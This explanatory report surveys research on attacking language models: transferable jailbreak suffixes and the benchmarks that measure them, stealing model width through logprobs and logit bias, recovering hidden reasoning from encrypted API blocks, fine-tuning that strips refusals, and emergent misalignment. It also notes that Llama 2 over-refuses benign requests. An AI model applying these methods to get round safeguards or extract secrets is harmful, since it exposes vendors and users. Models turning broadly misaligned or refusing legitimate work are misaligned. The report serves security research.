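Later tests gave much less consistent results. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) prepared new strings with the same groups of surrogates and tried them on 13 open models. On average, the strings had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Even strings prepared on one size of Llama 2 did not transfer reliably to the other.

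The models that resisted the attacks had been trained on people's or other models' preferences between answers. Vicuna and similar models, which had been trained only to imitate example answers, were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of attacks to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions about either model, because OpenAI could have changed the models without notice and outsiders did not know which filters OpenAI used with them.

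Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) reported a similar split in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defences. Strings prepared on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 4% of those to GPT-4. The best single string in the original paper had reached 34.5% on GPT-4, but the figures aren't comparable because Chao and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, harder requests and a stricter test of success. According to Schwinn and colleagues, some companies also updated their models soon after the 2023 paper. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had just blocked this kind of string.

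With open weights, researchers can investigate why a string transfers. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 strings for each of four open models and measured what they did to the models' internal activity. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones:

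$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

If a prompt produces activity a, and the same prompt with a string added produces activity a′, then the string's push away from refusal is

$$\Delta=a\cdot v-a'\cdot v$$

Strings with a larger push transferred more often, and prompts that activated the refusal direction less were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two prompts explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string for one worked on the other. Strings prepared on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 than strings prepared on Qwen worked on Llama. Researchers could not have made these measurements through an API that returns only text.

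Small changes to a model can stop attack strings from transferring to it altogether. *Snare* (2026) found that strings prepared on a base model stopped working on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the search but still prepared its strings on Vicuna. Their success rate was 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

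### How Vicuna and Llama 2 became standard targets

Zou and colleagues published their code and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, along with results for Vicuna and Llama 2. Anyone proposing a new attack could compare it with theirs on the same two models. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found mentions of Zou and colleagues' method in 376 of 932 papers on language-model attacks from 2023 to mid-2026.

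Researchers also had reason to choose small models because they needed less computing power. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), another public benchmark, reported that the method took 20 minutes to prepare one test on a 7-billion-parameter model with a powerful graphics processor. HarmBench covered 33 models, 24 of them open. JailbreakBench supported Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers could submit results for any model, but Chao and colleagues suggested including Vicuna and Llama 2 so that new attacks could be compared directly with earlier ones. Papers that followed this advice added to the results available for those two models, which gave later researchers more reason to use them.

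The pair was also useful because Vicuna was easy to jailbreak and Llama 2 was hard. Ball and colleagues included both for this reason in 2025, alongside newer models. But Llama 2 resisted jailbreaks partly because it was too cautious. In JailbreakBench's tests, it refused more than 60% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, while Vicuna refused 9%.

The benchmarks also standardised the attacker's goal. Iyer and colleagues found that HarmBench tests only attempts to get forbidden output. None of the six public benchmarks they examined tested attacks that overload a service or target a model's internals, although researchers had published both kinds.

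Researchers have begun to target newer models while continuing to use the old ones. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) focused on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B alongside the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and Llama 2, which were both more than three years old by then.

### Old, small models as stand-ins

Even in 2024, Vicuna and Llama 2 were poor guides to OpenAI's models. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on all four of JailbreakBench's models, with these success rates:

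| Attack | Access used | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided strings | Weights of the open models; transfer from Vicuna to the GPT models | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Requests reworded by another language model | Text | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| A popular hand-written prompt | Text | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A prompt template refined by random search | Token probabilities | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

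The hand-written prompt nearly always worked on Vicuna but never on GPT-4, so a researcher who tested only Vicuna would have overrated it. A researcher who tested only Llama 2 would have dismissed automated rewording, which never worked on that model but succeeded on a third of requests to GPT-4. The random search succeeded more often than the gradient-guided strings on every model, and it didn't need the weights.

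Small size was not the main reason for these mismatches. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and resistance within a model family. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training matters more. But HarmBench counts an attempt at a harmful task as a success even if the answer is wrong, so its scores are a poor measure of how much help a model could give. On copyright tasks, where the model had to actually reproduce the text, the largest models succeeded more often. A small model is therefore a worse stand-in for a larger one when the danger depends on what the model can do.

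Commercial systems also have protections outside the model. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may have to get past input and output filters and monitoring of users' behaviour. JailbreakBench includes a basic filter that rejects text with high perplexity, which meaningless strings usually have. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of the gradient-guided strings from 80% to 3%, but that of the random search only from 89% to 88%. These tests reused attacks prepared without the filter, so an attack adapted to it might do better.

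Monitoring limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who made 90 attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If a company suspended the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to about 10%. An attacker with a downloaded model faces no such limit, so a test that allows dozens of attempts may exaggerate the risk to a monitored service. Preparing strings offline reduces this difference, because only the final attempts reach the service.

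Vicuna and Llama 2 also predate models that write out long reasoning before they answer, so tests on them cannot show whether reasoning helps a model recognise a harmful request or gives an attacker something new to manipulate. Researchers can study small reasoning models with open weights. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, though these are much smaller than the full model.

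Another reason to study small open models, according to Jaiswal and colleagues, is that universities and small companies run them on their own hardware. The results matter to those users even if they don't apply to GPT-6. The models also have no central operator who could monitor use or quickly fix a weakness, and anyone can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. This is a reason to test whichever small models people are using, which includes Vicuna only if people still deploy it.

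Results from old attacks may be even more misleading than results from old models. In one follow-up test in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four existing attacks all had a 0% success rate, while the paper's new attack succeeded on more than a third of requests.

### What fixed weights make repeatable

The main argument for open models is that the target stays the same. If a company changes or withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Chao and colleagues applied this reasoning when they chose a model to judge whether attacks had succeeded. They picked the open-weight Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI might change it. Llama 3 agreed with human experts on 90.7% of examples, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4.

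Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics should put reliable findings ahead of breaking the newest commercial model. They say nobody has yet made even a 7-billion-parameter open model robust, so researchers can still learn plenty from one. The objections they list include the risk that work on simplified problems will create false confidence or soon become obsolete.

But researchers can use the same weights and still get very different results. Four papers tested gradient-guided strings on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

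| Paper | How it judged success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | No refusal phrases in the answer | 56% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | A classifier based on Llama 2 | 31.8% |
| Chao and colleagues | Llama 3 as judge | 3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No refusal phrases in the answer | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A classifier trained on human preferences | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 as judge | 18% |

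The choice of judge does not explain the whole range, because the papers also used different harmful requests and ran the search differently. But Nguyen and colleagues' three figures come from a single experiment, in which the method of judging made a large difference. The gap was wider for an attack that translated requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when Qwen3 judged the answers. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

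Random variation adds to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. With Qwen3 as the judge, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, although some of the answers were incoherent. A test that sent each request only once could have missed most of these requests. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven well-known jailbreak studies and found that each measured success differently.

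With published weights, another team can keep the model the same, change one of these conditions at a time and find what caused the disagreement. It cannot do this for GPT-4's fall from 34.5% to 4% if the earlier version is no longer available. Qwen3's fixed weights offer the same benefit as Vicuna's. Researchers need the 2023 models to compare new attacks with old results, but they can run equally repeatable tests on a current open model with filters around it.

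## Token probabilities and reasoning text that companies stopped showing

Researchers can hold an open model fixed and look inside it, but with a closed model they have only what the company's API returns. For years, OpenAI's and Google's APIs could return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, on request. In 2024, two groups of researchers used these probabilities to work out facts about commercial models that OpenAI had kept secret. The companies soon made this harder, and some of their newer models return no probabilities. Companies have also hidden the reasoning that many models now write before they answer.

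### Logits, logprobs and logit bias

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the model computes about 100,000 logits for every token it writes. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability and its logprob are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln p_i=z_i-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

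A logprob of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative logprobs. Each token's logprob is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token.

Developers wanted logprobs mainly as a measure of confidence. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide on Google's developer blog, Dong (2025) describes a program that sorts comments about a restaurant. For one lukewarm comment, the model answered "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%, and gave "Positive" less than 1%. The program could accept any answer above 90% and send the rest to a person. Dong also suggests using logprobs to offer the most likely next words as someone types and to check how well retrieved documents support an answer.

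Security researchers had other uses for logprobs. The perplexity measure that helped expose memorised text in GPT-2 is calculated from them, and the random-search jailbreak in JailbreakBench's tests used them to guide its search.

Logit bias lets a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. If a model has only two possible next tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 1 to the second logit makes both 50%. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI let customers add between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A large negative number bans a token, and a large positive one nearly forces the model to choose it. Customers used the setting to block unwanted words, restrict a model to a fixed set of answers and imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

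### How a model's outputs reveal its width

A typical language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state h. The number d is the model's width. A final matrix W, with one row per token and d columns, then converts the hidden state into logits:

$$z=W\cdot h$$

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the original LLaMA models, it ranged from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. A list of 32,000 logits therefore contains far fewer than 32,000 independent values.

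A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows why this matters. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and three different prompts produce these hidden states and logits:

| Hidden state | Token A, row (1, 0) | Token B, row (0, 1) | Token C, row (1, 1) | Token D, row (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

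The third list of logits is one third of the sum of the first two, which is (3, 3, 6, 0). Any other third prompt would also produce a combination of the first two lists, though with different multipliers, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (2, 1). An outsider who sees only the logits can therefore find the model's width by collecting lists until each new one is a combination of those already collected. The width equals the number of independent lists, called the rank, which is 2 here even though each list has four entries.

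Logprobs complicate the count of independent lists because each list is shifted by its own constant. In the example, the third list of logprobs is (−1.627, −1.627, −0.627, −2.627), while a third of the sum of the first two is (−1.305, −1.305, −0.305, −2.305). Every entry in the third list is lower by 0.322. An outsider who ignored this shift would count three independent lists and conclude that the width was 3.

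*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) removed the shift by subtracting each list's average from its entries. The three lists become (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25), (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75) and (0, 0, 1, −1), whether the outsider starts from logits or logprobs. The third is again a third of the sum of the first two.

Real models round their numbers, so a new list never fits the earlier ones perfectly. Researchers instead calculate how much the lists vary in each independent direction and look for a sudden drop. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, their estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. They estimated 757 for the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, and then found that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

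An outsider can also use the same lists to recover a matrix that is equivalent to W but not identical to it. The lists can't determine W exactly because doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged, and many other changes cancel out in the same way.

### Secrets recovered for a few dollars

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, but customers could combine these with logit bias to recover the rest. They could use the bias to push any token into the top five and then subtract the amount they had added. One of the five places had to go to a reference token to cancel the constant shift, so each query revealed four new values. A complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries. Finding the model's width, d, took fewer because it required only slightly more than d tokens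 per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were available in January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

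OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths because it was still selling those models. The researchers chose not to extract the final matrix of the last three models, and afterwards they deleted the data they had collected.

Carlini and colleagues described this as the first time anyone had stolen precise information about a deployed transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. But they recovered only one layer of each model and saw no obvious way to reach the others, whereas the attacks of 2016 copied entire models, though much simpler ones. Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer. The width is of some interest to competitors because it tends to rise with a model's total size.

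Finlayson and colleagues discovered the leak independently and published in the same month, March 2024. In February they had collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and errors in the team's code or in OpenAI's replies could only have raised the count. Since most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number for each token.

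This estimate is much less certain than the numbers OpenAI confirmed. The power-of-two convention has many exceptions, including babbage-002, with a width of 1,536, and two of the four original LLaMA models. The estimate also requires about 500 corrupted outputs to explain the gap between 4,096 and 4,600. Finlayson and colleagues' raw measurement does establish that the width was at most about 4,650. Anyone could have learned this upper limit for under $1,000, even though OpenAI had published nothing about the model's size.

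### A narrow repair in March 2024

Both groups considered how companies might respond. Removing logit bias would have stopped every method they knew of, but honest customers would have lost a useful setting. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, adding noise to the scores, or limiting how many biased queries a customer could send about one prompt. They also showed that a company could make a model look wider by adding random extra dimensions, so that the smallest GPT-2 could pass for a model with a width of 1,024.

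A less drastic option was to let customers use logit bias or logprobs, but not both in one request. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning logprobs for text that customers had written themselves but kept them for text that the model generated. Until then, customers could use logprobs to measure how well a model predicted any passage they chose.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published. A customer reported one change in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and dated it to 3 March. Logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose, but it no longer altered the returned logprobs, so customers could no longer use it to reveal hidden tokens.

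The change also broke a legitimate use. The same customer had been raising the scores of a few candidate answers so the list would show only their probabilities. After the change, the API returned an answer's probability only if the model ranked it near the top without a raised score.

An attacker could still recover logits by changing the bias and watching which token the model picked, but this took more work. Carlini and colleagues' best method without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough complete outputs to describe everything a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo could produce would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 with an older method that didn't use them. Withholding scores had also made extraction harder in 2016 without preventing it.

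Unusually, OpenAI made this change to models it was already selling, so the episode helps show how a withdrawal affects research. At least some of the researchers kept working with the numbers that were still available. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had both worked on the 2024 attack, later co-wrote a study that needed no logit bias.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2026) found that a single reply can reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. Computers hold numbers in formats of different lengths, and a shorter format can represent fewer values. If a format could store only multiples of 0.25, every logit would be a multiple of 0.25. Converting logits to logprobs shifts them all by the same constant, so the logprobs usually wouldn't be multiples of 0.25, but the gaps between them still would. Real formats space their values unevenly, so Zhang and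 colleagues searched for a constant that would turn all 20 logprobs back into values the format could hold.

Their method reliably distinguished four formats. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, as did Google's Gemini 2.0, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. OpenAI's 2024 fix had blocked one way of combining two settings, but the logprobs still contained information that the company had not meant to publish.

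### Newer models without logprobs

The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. By then its method no longer worked on some of the newest commercial models. According to the 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model, does not support logprobs. It also rejects custom values for temperature and a related setting, which control how randomly it chooses each token.

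Astra was probably not the first. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini found that logprobs were gone. The customer had been using them to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents. Someone replied that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered logprobs since o1-preview in 2024. If that is right, customers mostly lost logprobs by moving to newer models, not because OpenAI removed them from existing ones.

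Google, by contrast, at first expanded access to token probabilities. In July 2025, more than a year after the width attacks, it introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. Dong wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box".

Customers on Google's developer forum have since described losing access to logprobs. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a customer received an error from Gemini 2.5 Flash for a request that had worked the day before. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported the same for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reported that Google's newer programming interface had no setting for logprobs. Google had also limited their use at times, and a customer in *Get logprobs at output token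 level* reached a daily limit after three requests.

J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing token probabilities were a bug or a decision. Someone replied, without giving a reason, that the feature was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

Google's documentation does not settle whether the company withdrew logprobs on purpose. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google's page for a model released in July 2026, lists several settings that the model no longer accepts, including custom temperatures, but does not mention logprobs. *responseLogprobs*, Google's reference page for programmers, describes the logprobs setting as useful for debugging and for analysing a model's confidence. The evidence for a deliberate withdrawal is therefore a forum reply and customers' error messages.

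It is also unclear why either company stopped showing logprobs. Security is one possible reason, since logprobs had helped people extract secrets and refine jailbreaks. Competition is another, because detailed probabilities make it easier to train a copy of a model. But GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash also reject or ignore custom temperatures, so the companies may simply have wanted to support fewer settings.

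The change affects which attackers are realistic. *Beyond Indistinguishability* assumes an attacker can use an API that returns up to 20 token probabilities. Some services still allow this, but GPT-6 Astra does not. Assumptions based on current access can become outdated between the experiment and publication.

### What outside auditors could have done with the scores

Someone developing an attack can often do without the target's logprobs by imitating the service with an open model, as researchers did with image classifiers. But an auditor checking whether a company has quietly changed its model cannot use a substitute, because the auditor has to test that particular model.

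Finlayson and colleagues had this use in mind. All the outputs a model can produce lie in one small region of the much larger space of conceivable outputs, and they called this region the model's image. Two models almost never share one, so it works as a signature. By comparing outputs over time, a customer could draw conclusions like these:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
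| Same logits, same image | The company has changed nothing |
| Different logits, same image | The company has changed its hidden instructions to the model, or retrained part of it |
| A limited change in the image | The company has used LoRA, the cheap form of retraining |
| A different image | The company has retrained the whole model |

They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved many copies during training. A single output from one copy matched only that copy's image, not even those of the copies saved just before and after it. An auditor could use the same test to catch a company selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, although the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

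Such a test might have helped outsiders interpret the updates that some companies made after Zou and colleagues published their attack strings, because retraining a whole model would have changed its image but placing a filter in front of it would not.

Finlayson and colleagues preferred to think of the leak as a feature, and hoped companies would leave it in place so that customers could check what they were paying for. They argued that the harm was small because a competitor could not use a model's width to rebuild the model or improve their own. Carlini and colleagues also found no immediate danger. On this view, OpenAI and Google protected a commercial secret of modest value and made their models harder to audit.

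But the 2024 episode is also a good example of how disclosure should work. Carlini and colleagues told every company they knew to be vulnerable, tested only with permission, and published after OpenAI and Google had acted. They argued that malicious users would probably have found the leak anyway, and Finlayson and colleagues' independent discovery supports this. Carlini and colleagues also worried that someone might extend the attack to more of a model. OpenAI's repair was narrow, and customers could still use logprobs and logit bias for most of what they had done before. The audits that the repair made harder were largely hypothetical, because Finlayson and colleagues had tried their signature only on open models.

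Removing logprobs from newer models is harder to defend as a response to these attacks. OpenAI had already dealt with the cheap way of measuring a model's width, so removing the remaining numbers went well beyond what was needed. It also ended a test that had worked on commercial products. Zhang and colleagues used the test to show that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit to 16-bit logits between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but nobody can use it to find out what GPT-6 Astra uses. Fewer people can now attack such a model using its probabilities, but customers have lost one of their few ways to check it.

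### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning text raises the same conflict, with higher stakes. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and showed users a summary. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which displayed its reasoning in full, and published the model's weights. Researchers could then study how a reasoning model reached an answer, and competitors could train their own models on R1's reasoning.

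By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hid their models' full reasoning text or reduced it to a summary. They did this to stop competitors from copying it, and also for safety. Reasoning can contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out, and an attacker may learn from it how a model decides what to refuse. But the companies' APIs still sent the text to customers in encrypted form, and the customers' programs returned it with the next request so that the model could continue its reasoning.

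In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning from all three companies' models with only the access of an ordinary API customer.

The researchers had no original reasoning text to compare with what they recovered, so they could not prove that it was accurate word for word. Instead, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens that each API reported. On 120 programming problems, the recovered text was usually about as long as that number implied, and it was more detailed than the companies' own summaries. This is good evidence that they recovered most of the reasoning, but weaker evidence that every sentence was exact.

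The most serious consequences were for customers. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI systems, and many had included encrypted reasoning without knowing what was in it. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of it from public repositories and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. The credentials from real users' sessions included 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords. Some developers had removed sensitive details from their logs before sharing them, but missed those in the encrypted reasoning because they could not read it. In other cases, the personal information came from the model's stored memory of earlier conversations, not from the user's request.

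By handing out encrypted text, the companies therefore created a new attacker, a stranger who reads other people's reasoning in published logs. That attacker could also plant instructions inside an encrypted block, where a developer who reused the block would not see them. If the companies had shown the text openly, developers could have checked it, but competitors could have copied it. If they had kept it on their own servers, they would have avoided both problems but had to pay for storage.

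Panfilov and colleagues also found that the reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even when the model's visible answer was a safe refusal. Most jailbreak tests score only the visible answer, so they would count this as a successful defence. That is mostly right while the reasoning stays hidden, because the user never receives the information, but it is wrong if someone can recover the text. An outside tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell that there is anything to recover.

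Panfilov and colleagues informed the companies and proposed fixes, as Carlini and colleagues had done two years earlier. The case for a repair is much stronger this time because the leak exposed users' passwords, not just a model's dimensions. However, a repair that stops strangers from reading the reasoning will also stop researchers who want to know what a model wrote before it refused. Researchers can still study DeepSeek-R1 and other open reasoning models, but they cannot learn from them what Claude or GPT left out of its answer.

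## OpenAI's fine-tuning service, from opening to closure

In August 2023 OpenAI opened a service that trained a private copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on example conversations customers uploaded. This let outsiders change a closed model, rather than just see more of it through logprobs or reasoning text. Researchers could now study an attacker who retrains a leading commercial model without seeing its weights, and the first results came within two months. OpenAI added GPT-4o to the service in 2024. It is now closing the service and will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

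### How customers train a model they cannot see

Hosted fine-tuning requires little work from customers. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, they choose a Gemini model, upload a file of examples (ideally at least 100 to 500) and can adjust a few settings, such as how many times the training goes through the file. They get back a private address that their programs can send requests to. OpenAI's service was even simpler in 2023, when customers could change only the number of passes through the file.

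Each example contains standing instructions s, a user's message u and the answer a that the customer wants. Training looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes the wanted answers more likely across all m examples:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}-\ln p(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

The company keeps both θ and Δθ on its servers, but the customer writes every answer in the training examples. An example adds only 0.11 to the sum if the original model gives its answer a probability of 0.9, but 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest towards the answers the model was least likely to give, including answers to requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

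For this reason, companies screen what customers upload. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that it rejects any dataset that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". Some companies also filter the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In October 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested what such a customer could do to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also retrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For both models, they assumed that the attacker could choose the training data but had to use the training method that the vendor recommended or enforced. This assumption came directly from the terms of OpenAI's service, since someone with Llama 2's weights can use any training method.

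The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
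| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, with no harmful content | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each experiment gave the model different standing instructions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama 2 needed only five updates to the weights. Companies use thousands or even millions of examples to train models to refuse, and Qi and colleagues concluded that this training changes a model only superficially.

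The results for Alpaca and Dolly involve no attacker. A school that trained a tutoring chatbot on harmless lessons could weaken the chatbot's refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may lose some of its earlier safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Either way, a company can't prevent the problem just by keeping malicious customers out.

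Other groups soon turned to GPT-4. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* appeared in November 2023, and Pelrine and colleagues published their tests of the same service in December. The timing and the researchers' stated reasons suggest that the service influenced what they attacked. Qi and colleagues cited both Meta's release of Llama and OpenAI's new service as encouraging people to customise models, but they could have run half of their experiments without OpenAI. The service better explains why researchers attacked closed models through fine-tuning than why they studied retraining at all.

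### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The trained copy then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, on subjects such as power, harm and society. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly much more widely.

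Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to other requests. A test like Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions could therefore miss the change. A filter that looks for forbidden requests in the training data could also miss it, because the customer has uploaded what look like ordinary programming tasks.

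The service made this experiment possible on a leading closed model, but other researchers soon reproduced the effect without it. Later in 2025, they found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Even a very small LoRA update could cause it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to GPT-4o or OpenAI's training method.

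Open weights also let researchers look for causes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also found moderate to high overlap between how training shifted the model's activity on the training prompts and how it shifted activity on the unrelated test questions. A customer of OpenAI's service could measure the bad answers but not these internal changes.

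### Screening, constraining and checking

A company that offers fine-tuning can intervene before, during and after training. Qi and colleagues examined all three and found weaknesses in each.

The company can screen the data before training, as OpenAI already did in 2023, but OpenAI's screening let through all 100 openly harmful examples. Its general moderation tool, which customers could use separately, flagged only 17% of the harmful instructions and 21% of the harmful answers. Two other tools did about as badly. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so a better filter was already possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any of the other tools flagged the ten persona examples, which contained nothing harmful.

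OpenAI's screening seems to have improved quickly. By December 2023 it was rejecting the openly harmful datasets that Pelrine and colleagues uploaded, though not their harmless-looking one. Attackers then began to disguise their data. In June 2024 Halawi and colleagues described a method that first teaches the model a code and then trains it on harmful examples written in that code. A filter that can't decode the examples can't detect their harmful content, though it may flag the text as unusual.

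During training, the company can mix its own safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, into the attacker's files. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten to the persona examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. Both lowered rates were still well above the original model's. For the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better.

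Another option is to penalise the copy for drifting from the original. In a simple version, the company adds a term to the sum that training minimises:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\ln p(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)\;+\;\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

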